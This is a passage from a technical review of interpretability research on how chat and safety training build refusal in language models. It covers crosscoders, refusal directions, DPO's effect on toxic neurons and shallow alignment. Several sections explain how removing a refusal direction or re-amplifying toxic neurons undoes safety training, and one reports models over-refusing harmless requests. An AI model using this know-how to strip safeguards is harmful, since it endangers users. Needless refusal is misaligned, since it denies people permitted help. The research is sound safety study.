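Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns from two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder receives their activations from the same layer, joined end to end. Its encoder turns the pair into one list of latent activations:

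fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ(base)·h(base) + eⱼ(chat)·h(chat) + bⱼ)

Here h is a model's activation vector, eⱼ and bⱼ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two decoders then rebuild each model's activation from the same list, leaving out a constant term:

h(base) ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base)

h(chat) ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat)

A latent therefore fires equally for both models, and only its two decoder vectors differ. If a concept matters to the chat model alone, its base vector should shrink to nothing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with the relative norm:

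Δⱼ = ½ (1 + (|dⱼ(chat)| − |dⱼ(base)|) / max(|dⱼ(chat)|, |dⱼ(base)|))

The value is 0 if the chat vector has zero length, 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long, and 1 if the base vector has zero length. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if its value is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector.

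Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, and only 4,000 to 5,000 were specific to each model. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports the same grouping in Gemma 2 2B, where about 225 of the 16,384 latents were chat-specific and about 60 were base-specific.

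These small numbers seem to be evidence of reuse, but refusal might need only a handful of new latents. The crosscoder is also biased towards shared latents. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared latent reduces the reconstruction error for two models, while an exclusive latent reduces it for only one. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, shared latents therefore fill most of it. The exclusive latents in their experiments fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts, probably because each had to cover more to be worth including.

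Shared latents can also hide changes. In Claude, the two decoder vectors of almost every shared latent pointed the same way, but for a few thousand latents their correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the chat model was using an old concept in a new way, but they did not investigate further.

### Latents that only look new

The original crosscoder can also make the opposite mistake and label a concept chat-only when both models have it. Minder and colleagues traced this to the L1 penalty, which keeps most latents inactive by adding a cost to the training loss:

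λ Σ fⱼ (|dⱼ(base)| + |dⱼ(chat)|)

One artefact, complete shrinkage, arises because the penalty shortens every decoder vector. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1, and its concept contributes 1 unit to the chat activation and 0.3 to the base activation. For a true contribution c and a decoder vector of length d, training minimises (c − d)² + λd, which gives d = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ at 0.6, the chat vector has length 0.7 and the base vector has length 0. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although the concept is present in both.

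The other artefact, latent decoupling, splits one concept across two latents. If a concept fires at the same times in both models, the crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent, for a penalty of f(|d(base)| + |d(chat)|), or with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, for a penalty of f|d(base)| + f|d(chat)|. The penalties are equal, so training does not favour the shared latent.

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a latent's chat vector and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations over many texts:

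β(base) = the β that minimises Σ |β f d(chat) − h(base)|²

They calculate β(chat) in the same way and divide the first number by it. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Applying the method to parts of the activation identifies the artefact. Complete shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, whereas decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, where other latents represent it. In the shrinkage example, the ratio for the error is 0.3, above the limit of 0.2 that Minder and colleagues set for a genuine chat-specific latent.

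To fix this, they replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k strongest latent activations across a batch of n inputs and sets the others to zero. The loss no longer penalizes long decoder vectors, so it doesn't push useful ones to zero. A shared latent also takes up only one of the n × k places, while a split pair would take up two.

The table shows how many latents each type of crosscoder labelled as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and how many of those labels were false. A label counts as false if the overall ratio exceeded 0.6.

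| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The L1 crosscoder thus greatly overestimated how many features were new. The models in the last two rows had already been through post-training, and further training on medicine or reasoning added no features that BatchTopK labelled as exclusive.

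The BatchTopK counts are probably too low, however, because the bias towards shared latents remains. Training favours a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1 in a single model. Minder and colleagues removed this bias by giving each model its own budget. This produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased, and the number of genuine chat-only latents did not rise.

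### Refusal latents in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues examined the chat-only latents of their BatchTopK crosscoder, trained on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Several responded to different kinds of prompts that a chat model might refuse. One fired strongly on a question about building a bomb and not at all on "Why are men so evil?" or a remark about disliking French people. Another fired strongly on those two prompts and not on the bomb question. A third fired on all of these and on "Should sex hurt?", so it seems to detect sensitive topics generally. A fourth fired after the model had already refused. This variety fits the finding by Joad and colleagues that different categories of refusal have distinct directions.

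The researchers tested whether the latents affect answers by adding the latents' chat vectors to the activations while the model read "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful instructions, the model first declined, citing complexity and safety, and then gave general information about making cheese. With the latent for stereotypes, it warned against stereotypes before explaining how to make cheese, but this required five times the latent's highest normal activation. The latents influence how an answer begins, but neither sustained a refusal in this example.

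These chat-only latents may represent old concepts in new use rather than concepts that chat training created. Suppose the base model has a concept of refusing that fires on written refusals, and chat training makes it fire on harmful requests too. An ideal crosscoder would learn a shared latent for the written refusals and a chat-only latent for the requests, both with the same direction in the chat model. The chat-only latent would also pass latent scaling, because the concept is absent from the base model's activations on those requests. Minder and colleagues acknowledge as a significant limitation that their method cannot distinguish a new concept from an existing one whose "activation patterns" have shifted.

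Comparing the directions of latents gives some indication of whether a chat-only latent is a new concept. If it is an old concept firing in new places, its chat vector should match the base vector of some other latent. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that both models have the concept but use it differently.

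The BatchTopK crosscoder had no such matches, even when the search included shared latents. This is evidence against the simplest form of reuse, but the threshold was strict, since 39% of the shared latents had a cosine of 0.9 or lower between their own two vectors. A chat-only latent could also combine several old concepts and match none of them closely.

About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the tokens of the chat template. Zhao and colleagues had found that refusal forms at least partly at these tokens, so latents involved in refusal could well appear there. But base models are trained on little text in this format, and almost anything a chat model represents at a template token will be missing from its base model at the same position. A latent can therefore count as chat-only because it fires on template tokens, even if the base model represents the same concept elsewhere.

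### How much of the behaviour the latents explain

Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the difference in behaviour their crosscoders capture. They ran text through the base model up to layer 13. In the resulting activation, they replaced the part that the crosscoder reconstructed with its reconstruction of the chat activation. They passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the next-token probabilities with those of the real chat model.

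The full gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities when nothing is replaced. The crosscoder's reconstruction closed 59% of this gap over whole answers and 78% over the first nine tokens measured, where the gap was more than three times as large. But the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over whole answers (the two shares need not add up to 100%). Much of what chat training changed therefore lies outside the crosscoder's dictionary, and nobody has checked whether that part is new or old.

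These figures describe ordinary conversations, not refusals. Minder and colleagues also left out the first token of each answer, which often determines whether the model refuses, to make a fair comparison with another test. The 78% is therefore weak evidence about how well the crosscoder captures refusal.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, got better results by training a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference h(chat) − h(base). The autoencoder closed 88% of the gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder, and its reconstruction error closed only 30%. A smaller version with 2,304 latents still closed 82%. Only about 100 latents were active at a time, which suggests that the effect of chat training on any one token is fairly compact.

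Subtraction can't show whether the chat model is reusing an old concept, though. If an old concept fires only in the chat model on a given input, all of it remains in the difference, just as a new concept would. A difference autoencoder is good at finding what changed on each input, but it doesn't capture where the base model used the same concept.

Dumas and colleagues found a more direct hint of reuse by replacing the layers of Gemma's base model with the chat model's layers, a few at a time. With half the layers replaced, the model began to follow instructions. But early in the replacement, when asked who had trained it, it said it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. It correctly named Google only after they had replaced the layers up to about layer 20 to 25. The researchers guess that the chat layers represented that the model was a chatbot, and the remaining base layers turned this into the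 name of the most familiar chatbot on the web. If so, the base layers could already use a signal that chat training had strengthened.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended crosscoders to models with different architectures. They countered the bias towards shared latents by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In tests on artificial data with known concepts, this design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model but usually produced more false positives. When they used it to compare GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a latent specific to GPT-OSS that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

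The copyright latent shows that two finished models can differ in a specific refusal mechanism. It doesn't show whether the mechanism came from pretraining or post-training, because neither model is the other's base model. The reserved latents are also exclusive to one model by design, so their existence alone isn't evidence that a concept is new.

### Reading a chat model with its base model's dictionary

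Another approach is to train a sparse autoencoder on the base model alone and see how well it describes the chat model. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues did this in *Feature Drift* (2026) for six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained each autoencoder on pretraining text and measured the share of variation in activations that it failed to explain.

Moving from pretraining text to conversations within the base model raised the unexplained share by about 5 percentage points. Switching to the chat model added only 2 to 3 more, so most of the increase came from the unfamiliar kind of text. The base autoencoders did about 9 points worse than autoencoders trained on the chat models, even though the chat autoencoders had only a quarter as much training data.

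Chat training barely changes most activations, which could by itself explain why the base dictionaries work well. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The dictionary's reconstruction was still closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. Of all the latents active in either model on these tokens, only 10% to 50% were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that chat training changes when existing latents fire.

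Low overlap is partly expected because the researchers selected tokens where the activations differed. Good average reconstruction is also weak evidence about refusal in particular. Arditi and colleagues could suppress refusal by removing a single direction, so the part of an activation that matters for refusal can be very small. The 2 to 3 points that the base dictionary loses could easily include it.

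The researchers therefore studied refusal separately in Gemma 2 2B. They searched for latents in the base dictionary that fired more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They took the top 64 latents from each search and combined their vectors to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. They then removed or added each approximation in the chat model.

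| | Latents picked from chat activations | Latents picked from base activations |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful prompts after removal | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

Only five latents appeared in both sets, so the latents that distinguish harmful prompts in the base model are mostly not the ones that control refusal in the chat model. This agrees with the low similarity Reblitz-Richardson measured between the base and chat directions in Olmo 3, and with the failure of base refusal directions to transfer in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. If refusal reuses features from the base model, chat training must draw on latents that are mostly inactive on harmful prompts in that model.

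Some of the difference comes from the method. The chat-picked latents and the refusal direction come from the same contrast in the same model, so these latents will necessarily approximate the direction better. The researchers also took the chat activations at the end of the chat template and the base activations at a newline after the request, which could reduce the overlap independently of training.

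The success of the chat-picked latents is more informative, because all their vectors came from a dictionary trained only on the base model. A cosine of 0.51 is well above the roughly 0.17 that 64 random vectors would give in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. But it also means the approximation covers only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could be new, or could consist of many other old latents with smaller contributions.

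This is fairly good evidence that chat training can build refusal largely from directions the base model already uses, but weaker evidence that those directions keep their old meanings. Dumas and colleagues applied a base dictionary to the same chat model and could not interpret the latents that seemed most specific to chat. Possible reasons they suggest include interference from template tokens and a dictionary that was too small. Without a reliable interpretation of each latent in both models, we may be able to show that chat training reuses a direction, but not that the direction still represents the same concept.

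### Linking chat refusals to base refusals

The tied crosscoder addresses this by comparing the texts on which each model uses a concept. It gives every concept three latents, which fire for the base model only, for the chat model only, or for both:

h(base) ≈ Σ (fⱼ(shared) + fⱼ(base-only)) dⱼ(base)

h(chat) ≈ Σ (fⱼ(shared) + fⱼ(chat-only)) dⱼ(chat)

When the chat model uses an old concept in new contexts, the crosscoder no longer has to represent it with a separate latent that looks new. The existing latent can keep its decoder vectors and activate through its chat-only part. The loss puts an extra penalty on the exclusive parts, so the crosscoder uses the shared part where it can.

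Its developers trained one on Gemma 2 2B and found two groups of latents related to refusal. In one group, the chat-only latent fired most strongly where an assistant refuses a user, while the base-only latent fired on refusals in web text, such as replies to questions and requests. In the other, the chat-only latent fired on similar refusals by an assistant, but the base-only latent fired on legal and medical disclaimers. They concluded that the chat model's refusals draw on several kinds of refusal already present in the base model.

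The link between refusals and disclaimers is the most specific evidence here for reuse, because it suggests which old concepts chat training drew on. But this evidence consists of a few examples, which the developers interpreted by reading the texts with the highest activations. The design also depends on the latents in a group representing one concept, while the extra penalty encourages the crosscoder to merge different concepts. The examples also don't explain what triggers a refusal, since the chat-only latents fired on refusals that were already under way.

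The developers looked for that trigger by testing whether harm and refusal share more latents after chat training. They used separate autoencoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and made two lists of latents for each model. The first contained latents that fired more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and the second contained latents that fired more on texts likely to continue with "I cannot" than on texts likely to continue with "Yes". Of the latents on either list, about 19% were on both for the base model and about 39% for the chat model. The developers write in their summary that harm and refusal are more correlated in the base model, but these figures show the reverse.

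If chat training reuses existing features, we would expect a stronger link between harm and refusal in the chat model, because the base model already has both concepts and chat training ties them together. But longer lists also raise the score. Two random lists that each contain a third of all latents would score 0.20, and two that each contain half would score 0.33. Longer lists in the chat model could therefore produce much of the increase even if harm and refusal were no more closely linked.

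Following individual latents through training would be a better test. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a dictionary from the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tune the dictionary too. Applying this method to safety training could show whether a latent for written refusals gradually begins to fire on harmful requests, or whether its direction changes so much that it can no longer be called the same concept.

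## Supervised, preference and reinforcement training compared

To tell which stage of post-training caused a difference between a base model and the finished chat model, researchers need checkpoints from between the stages. The Allen Institute for AI released these for its 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers applied supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on preference data that included the model's own answers, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last stage, a program checks each answer, for example against the known solution of a maths problem, and the model receives a reward if the answer passes.

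### The OLMo 2 checkpoints

Andrey Labunets tracked refusal across this series in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*. At each checkpoint, Labunets used 60 harmful prompts to compute a refusal direction at every layer, removed it, and measured how much the refusal rate fell. The base model rarely refused, so its direction could reflect little preparation to refuse, and removing it barely changed the refusal rate. The four later checkpoints (one after supervised fine-tuning, one after DPO and two from reinforcement learning) refused nearly every prompt.

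The supervised checkpoint already had a direction whose removal lowered refusal. Removal had a substantially larger effect from the DPO checkpoint onwards, even though the directions from the supervised and later checkpoints all closely matched the final model's at every layer.

Du and colleagues had found a similar difference between the supervised and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but those two models had separate training histories. In OLMo 2, each checkpoint was trained from the previous one, so the greater sensitivity to removal arose after the supervised stage.

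This does not establish that DPO caused the larger effect, because the stages also differ in their data, length and optimisation settings. Labunets calls the comparison descriptive. In separate supervised fine-tuning runs by Labunets, the effect of removing the direction peaked and then declined within a single run. The supervised OLMo checkpoint could therefore differ from the later ones partly because of when its training stopped. Reinforcement learning is a less likely explanation, since the DPO checkpoint already showed the larger effect.

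### Why one direction carries so much

Labunets proposes that refusal is concentrated in so few directions because the refusals in training data begin alike. Take a training example whose refusal opens with token t. Let h be the last-layer activation just before the answer, and let wₖ be the vector that the output layer uses to score token k. Supervised fine-tuning lowers −log p(t), and the gradient of this loss with respect to h is

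−wₜ + Σ pₖwₖ

where pₖ is the probability the model currently gives to token k. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h towards the vector for t and away from the average vector of the tokens the model expected. If every refusal begins with "I", the first term is the same in every example. Only the second term depends on the prompt, and it varies little if the model expects similar openings. The pushes then add up along nearly the same line.

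Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank of a matrix M, which depends on its singular values:

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line and n if they spread evenly over n directions. To apply it to the training targets, write a matrix T with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of its opening token and zeros elsewhere. The squared singular values of T are then simply the numbers of refusals that begin with each token. They add up to the number of refusals, N, and the largest is the count for the commonest opening. Hence

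sr(T) = N / (count of the commonest opening) = 1 / (frequency of the commonest opening)

If 90% of refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1.1. If four openings are equally common, it is 4. A long tail of rare openings raises it very little. If half the refusals begin with "I" and the rest each begin differently, the stable rank is still only 2.

This lemma concerns the targets, and it may not carry over to the activations, because different opening words may have similar vectors and the gradient has to pass back through many layers. Labunets therefore kept 80 harmful prompts fixed and paired them with refusals that had between 1 and 16 possible openings. The stable rank of the last-layer gradients rose with the number of openings but soon levelled off. At layer 7 of 16, the stable rank was on average 2.3 times as high as near the output.

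A theorem in the study shows that multiplying by a matrix whose largest singular value is κ times its smallest can change the stable rank by a factor of at most κ². In a linear map that Labunets fitted between the two layers, κ was about 15, which allows a factor of more than 200. The measured increase is consistent with the theorem, but this is weak evidence because almost any change would be.

Training affects activations indirectly, by changing weights. To measure this effect, Labunets took one very small training step on the first word of a single example, recorded how the activations moved, and restored the weights. At layer 7, steps towards refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. These movements had a stable rank of about 1 to 3 across 60 prompts, as did the displacements of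 harmful prompts from the harmless average. The main axis of movement only partly matched the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.56.

This test is limited because it used the finished Instruct model. A small step that makes refusal more likely tends to strengthen whatever pathway the model already uses, so some match would appear even if the direction had a different origin. The low stable rank of the harmful displacements is also ambiguous, because anything the harmful prompts share, such as harmfulness or style, would lower it. Repeated openings plausibly explain why the preparation to refuse is so concentrated, but they do not explain the part of the direction that represents harm.

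### Varying the opening words

If repeated openings make refusal easy to remove, varied openings should make it harder to remove. Labunets tested this by training the OLMo 2 Instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Every run used the same questions, but the refusals in a run had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words, each used about equally often. By the lemma, the targets had stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. To compare models that refused about equally often, Labunets used the first checkpoint in each run that refused at least 60% of the questions.

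As the openings became more varied, the stable rank of the activations rose and removing the refusal direction had less effect. Labunets also followed two of the runs through training. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate by up to 55 percentage points in the run with 8 openings and up to 37.5 points in the run with 16. That is a difference of seven refusals on 40 questions, so the finding that the effect shrank is more credible than the measured size of the change.

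Each opening word in the refusals came with its own short phrase, so the variety of whole phrases, not just of first words, may have helped. The model had also already learned to refuse in ordinary safety training. Labunets tried removing only one direction, and if refusal is spread over several, an attacker might simply have to remove several. Labunets left that test for later work and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

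*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a related effect in OLMo 2, where training on prompts that mentioned a date cutoff led the model to begin answers with "As an AI language model". The developers filtered such prompts out of the 866,138 they used for supervised fine-tuning of the 1-billion-parameter model. A narrow group of examples can evidently teach a model a stock opening that it then uses elsewhere.

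### What DPO does to toxic text

Labunets derived the gradient only for supervised fine-tuning. The DPO gradient is even simpler at a single position where the preferred response has token a and the rejected response has token b. The loss depends on the difference between the two tokens' log probabilities, in which the terms for all other tokens cancel. As *MetaSteer* (2026) explains, the gradient with respect to the last activation therefore always lies along wₐ − w_b. The probabilities of other tokens don't affect its direction or size.

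DPO might concentrate refusal further if many preference pairs contrast the same two opening words, such as "I" and "Sure". But varied pairs produce varied directions, and an opening word shared by both responses contributes nothing. In the OLMo 2 series, the stable rank changed little after supervised fine-tuning, which is some evidence that greater concentration isn't why removal worked better in later checkpoints.

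The best-known early study of DPO's internal effects concerns toxic language and not refusal. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, worked with GPT-2 Medium, an older model with about 355 million parameters. They treated each MLP as a collection of neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ·x)

Here kᵢ determines which inputs activate neuron i, and vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. A probe was trained on about 560,000 labelled comments and used to find neurons whose output vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe. Many of these neurons promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one such vector from the last layer made the model's text less toxic, so the vectors affected what it wrote.

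Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights barely changed. Every parameter, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before DPO. Small changes across many earlier neurons shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less. For example, if kᵢ·x was 0.5, a shift that contributes −0.6 brings it to −0.1, and the neuron almost stops contributing without any change to its own weights.

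One influential view is that safety training bypasses abilities that remain in place. In support of this view, Lee and colleagues enlarged the input vectors of just seven toxic neurons in a model trained with DPO, and its toxicity returned to 0.458. They suspected that DPO makes small, scattered changes because it penalizes drifting from the starting model, and suggested that a more robust method might remove the toxic components, as unlearning tries to do.

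Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity is due to lower activation of toxic neurons in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They set selected neurons in four pre-DPO models to their average activations after DPO. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores, where "toxic neurons" are the 256 most aligned with toxicity.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Toxic neurons reset | Four groups reset |
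|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. Most of the effect came from slight changes across the whole network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the activations away from toxicity, and the rest moved them towards it. The model became less toxic because the first group had the larger total effect. Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups, according to whether their output vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations had been positive or negative. After DPO, some of these neurons promoted toxicity less and others counteracted it more.

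Resetting all four groups matched or exceeded the effect of DPO in two models and came close in the other two. This is partly to be expected, because the groups contain every neuron that moved in the helpful direction and none that moved the other way. The result for the toxic neurons is more important. It undermines the idea that silencing a few toxic neurons explains most of the improvement, though it does not contradict the finding that DPO barely changes the weights.

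Neither study shows how DPO teaches refusal. The models in both studies learned to continue text less toxically, whereas learning to decline a request requires a different kind of answer.

### Different objectives from the same starting model

Some recent studies train the same model with different objectives, which removes many of the differences between released checkpoints. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model with supervised fine-tuning, with DPO, or with one followed by the other. They trained models to show either more or less of two behaviours, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever they say).

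For each behaviour, Wang and colleagues selected the MLP neurons that best predicted it and found the main directions in which these neurons varied when the behaviour occurred. They compared these directions with those in the base model. An overlap of 1 means the two sets of directions span the same space, and 0 means they are at right angles. The average overlap was 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, while preference training mostly changes how the model uses the existing geometry.

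Their behavioural results suggest another explanation. The table shows the overlap for sycophancy and the first of two behavioural scores they report.

| Training | Aim | Overlap with base | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | More sycophancy | 0.773 | 0.886 |
| Supervised | Less sycophancy | 0.804 | 0.442 |
| DPO | More sycophancy | 0.938 | 0.370 |
| DPO | Less sycophancy | 0.939 | 0.342 |
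| Supervised, then DPO | More sycophancy | 0.721 | 0.851 |
| Supervised, then DPO | Less sycophancy | 0.605 | 0.389 |

The two DPO models were trained towards opposite aims but scored nearly the same, so DPO alone may have preserved the geometry because it hardly changed the behaviour. The supervised models differed far more in behaviour and also moved further from the base model. Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning moved them further still. A fair comparison would use models whose behaviour had changed by similar amounts, as Labunets did by matching refusal rates.

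*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) gives better support for the idea that DPO can rely on existing structure. It compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers to each prompt against one another, on training models to use information in a supplied text. DPO improved this most and GRPO hardly at all, yet at least seven of the eight most important attention heads after DPO were the same as in the base model. But base models already use context fairly well, whereas many seldom refuse, so refusal may need more new structure.

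Crosscoder comparisons of supervised and reinforcement training are inconclusive. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained one crosscoder to compare a base model with its supervised version and another to compare it with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Most latents were shared in both comparisons, but the distributions of model-specific latents differed sharply between them. Minder and colleagues found that many latents had been falsely labelled model-specific in their own work, so this difference needs the same checks.

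### Comparisons on refusal itself

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared the three kinds of training on safety in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They first gave Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct light supervised fine-tuning on about 3,600 examples of reasoning about harmful requests. They then trained the resulting model further with reinforcement learning, preference training or more supervised fine-tuning, using the same prompts and a similar amount of computation. For example, they collected eight written answers per prompt for supervised fine-tuning, to match the eight sampled in reinforcement learning.

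Reinforcement learning gave the best balance between resisting harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It also separated harmful from harmless prompts more clearly in the model's activations than training without reasoning or without reinforcement learning did. The clearer separation could reflect better recognition of harm or preparation of more distinct responses. The starting model had already been through ordinary post-training, so the experiment shows what further safety training adds, not how refusal first forms.

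The benefit also depended heavily on the reward. When Kim and colleagues rewarded only safe answers to harmful prompts, the reward soon stopped rising, the model's reasoning became short, and it refused harmless requests too. They avoided this by adding harmless and ambiguous prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness. *Beyond SFT* (2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning gives reasoning models a better balance of safety and reasoning ability, while the gains from supervised fine-tuning vary with the model and the dataset.

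Later training stages can also weaken refusal, in contrast to the pattern in the OLMo 2 series. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) follows two versions of a model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. DPO after supervised fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 84.3% to 59.0% in one version and from 79.6% to 69.1% in the other. Reinforcement learning on a number puzzle also reduced their refusal somewhat. Objectives that compare responses or reward correct answers do not inherently favour refusal, so their effect on it depends on the response pairs and rewards used.

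DPO can appear to succeed without producing any refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes attempts to use DPO on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model before safety fine-tuning. In one attempt, the model learned to prefer the refusal in almost every training pair but refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. If training raises the probability of a refusal from 0.1% to 0.2% and makes the rejected answer a million times less likely, the loss is close to zero, but nearly all the probability still belongs to other answers, many of which may comply. The supervised fine-tuning loss, by contrast, stays high until the refusal itself becomes likely. The toy models of Jain and colleagues did learn to refuse, but through a version of DPO weighted towards the preferred response.

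## Why most of the change sits in the first words of the answer

Supervised fine-tuning can make a whole refusal likely by changing little more than its first few words, because a text that opens with an apology usually continues as an apology. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that ordinary safety training mostly does this. They call the result shallow safety alignment, meaning that a chat model's token probabilities differ from its base model's mainly at the start of the answer.

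To measure the difference, they took 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark and used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards to write harmful answers. They fed each answer to a chat model and its base model one token at a time. At each position k they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions:

D(k) = Σ π(chat)(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) · log[ π(chat)(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / π(base)(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ]

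Here x is the request, y is the harmful answer, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. For both Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

Lin and colleagues had made a similar comparison on the chat model's own answers, but harmful answers are a better test. If safety training had affected the whole answer, the chat model would still favour a refusal and diverge from the base model, however long the harmful text already was. Some of the concentration in the first words is not specific to safety, because the crosscoder study of Gemma 2 2B also found a larger gap between the base and chat models over the first nine tokens in ordinary conversations.

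### A base model with a refusal opening

Llama-2 7B chat began its answers to the HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues placed openings like these at the start of a base model's answer and let the model continue. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 rated harmful.

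| Opening supplied | Llama-2 base | Llama-2 chat | Gemma base | Gemma chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 0 | 85.4 | 2.1 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 0 | 8.7 | 0 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |

With the longest opening, the base models were nearly as safe as the chat models. Pretraining had evidently taught them how to continue a refusal, so safety training only had to make them start one. The figures may slightly overstate the base models' safety. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as harmful, so a rambling or irrelevant continuation counted as safe.

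### Why later words carry little training signal

In supervised fine-tuning, a token with probability p adds −log p to the loss. The gradient with respect to its logit has size 1 − p, so a token the model already expects produces only a weak push. These invented probabilities show what a base model might contribute to learning one refusal:

| Token | p in the base model | Loss, −log p | Push, 1 − p |
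|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| cannot | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| help | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| with | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| that | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

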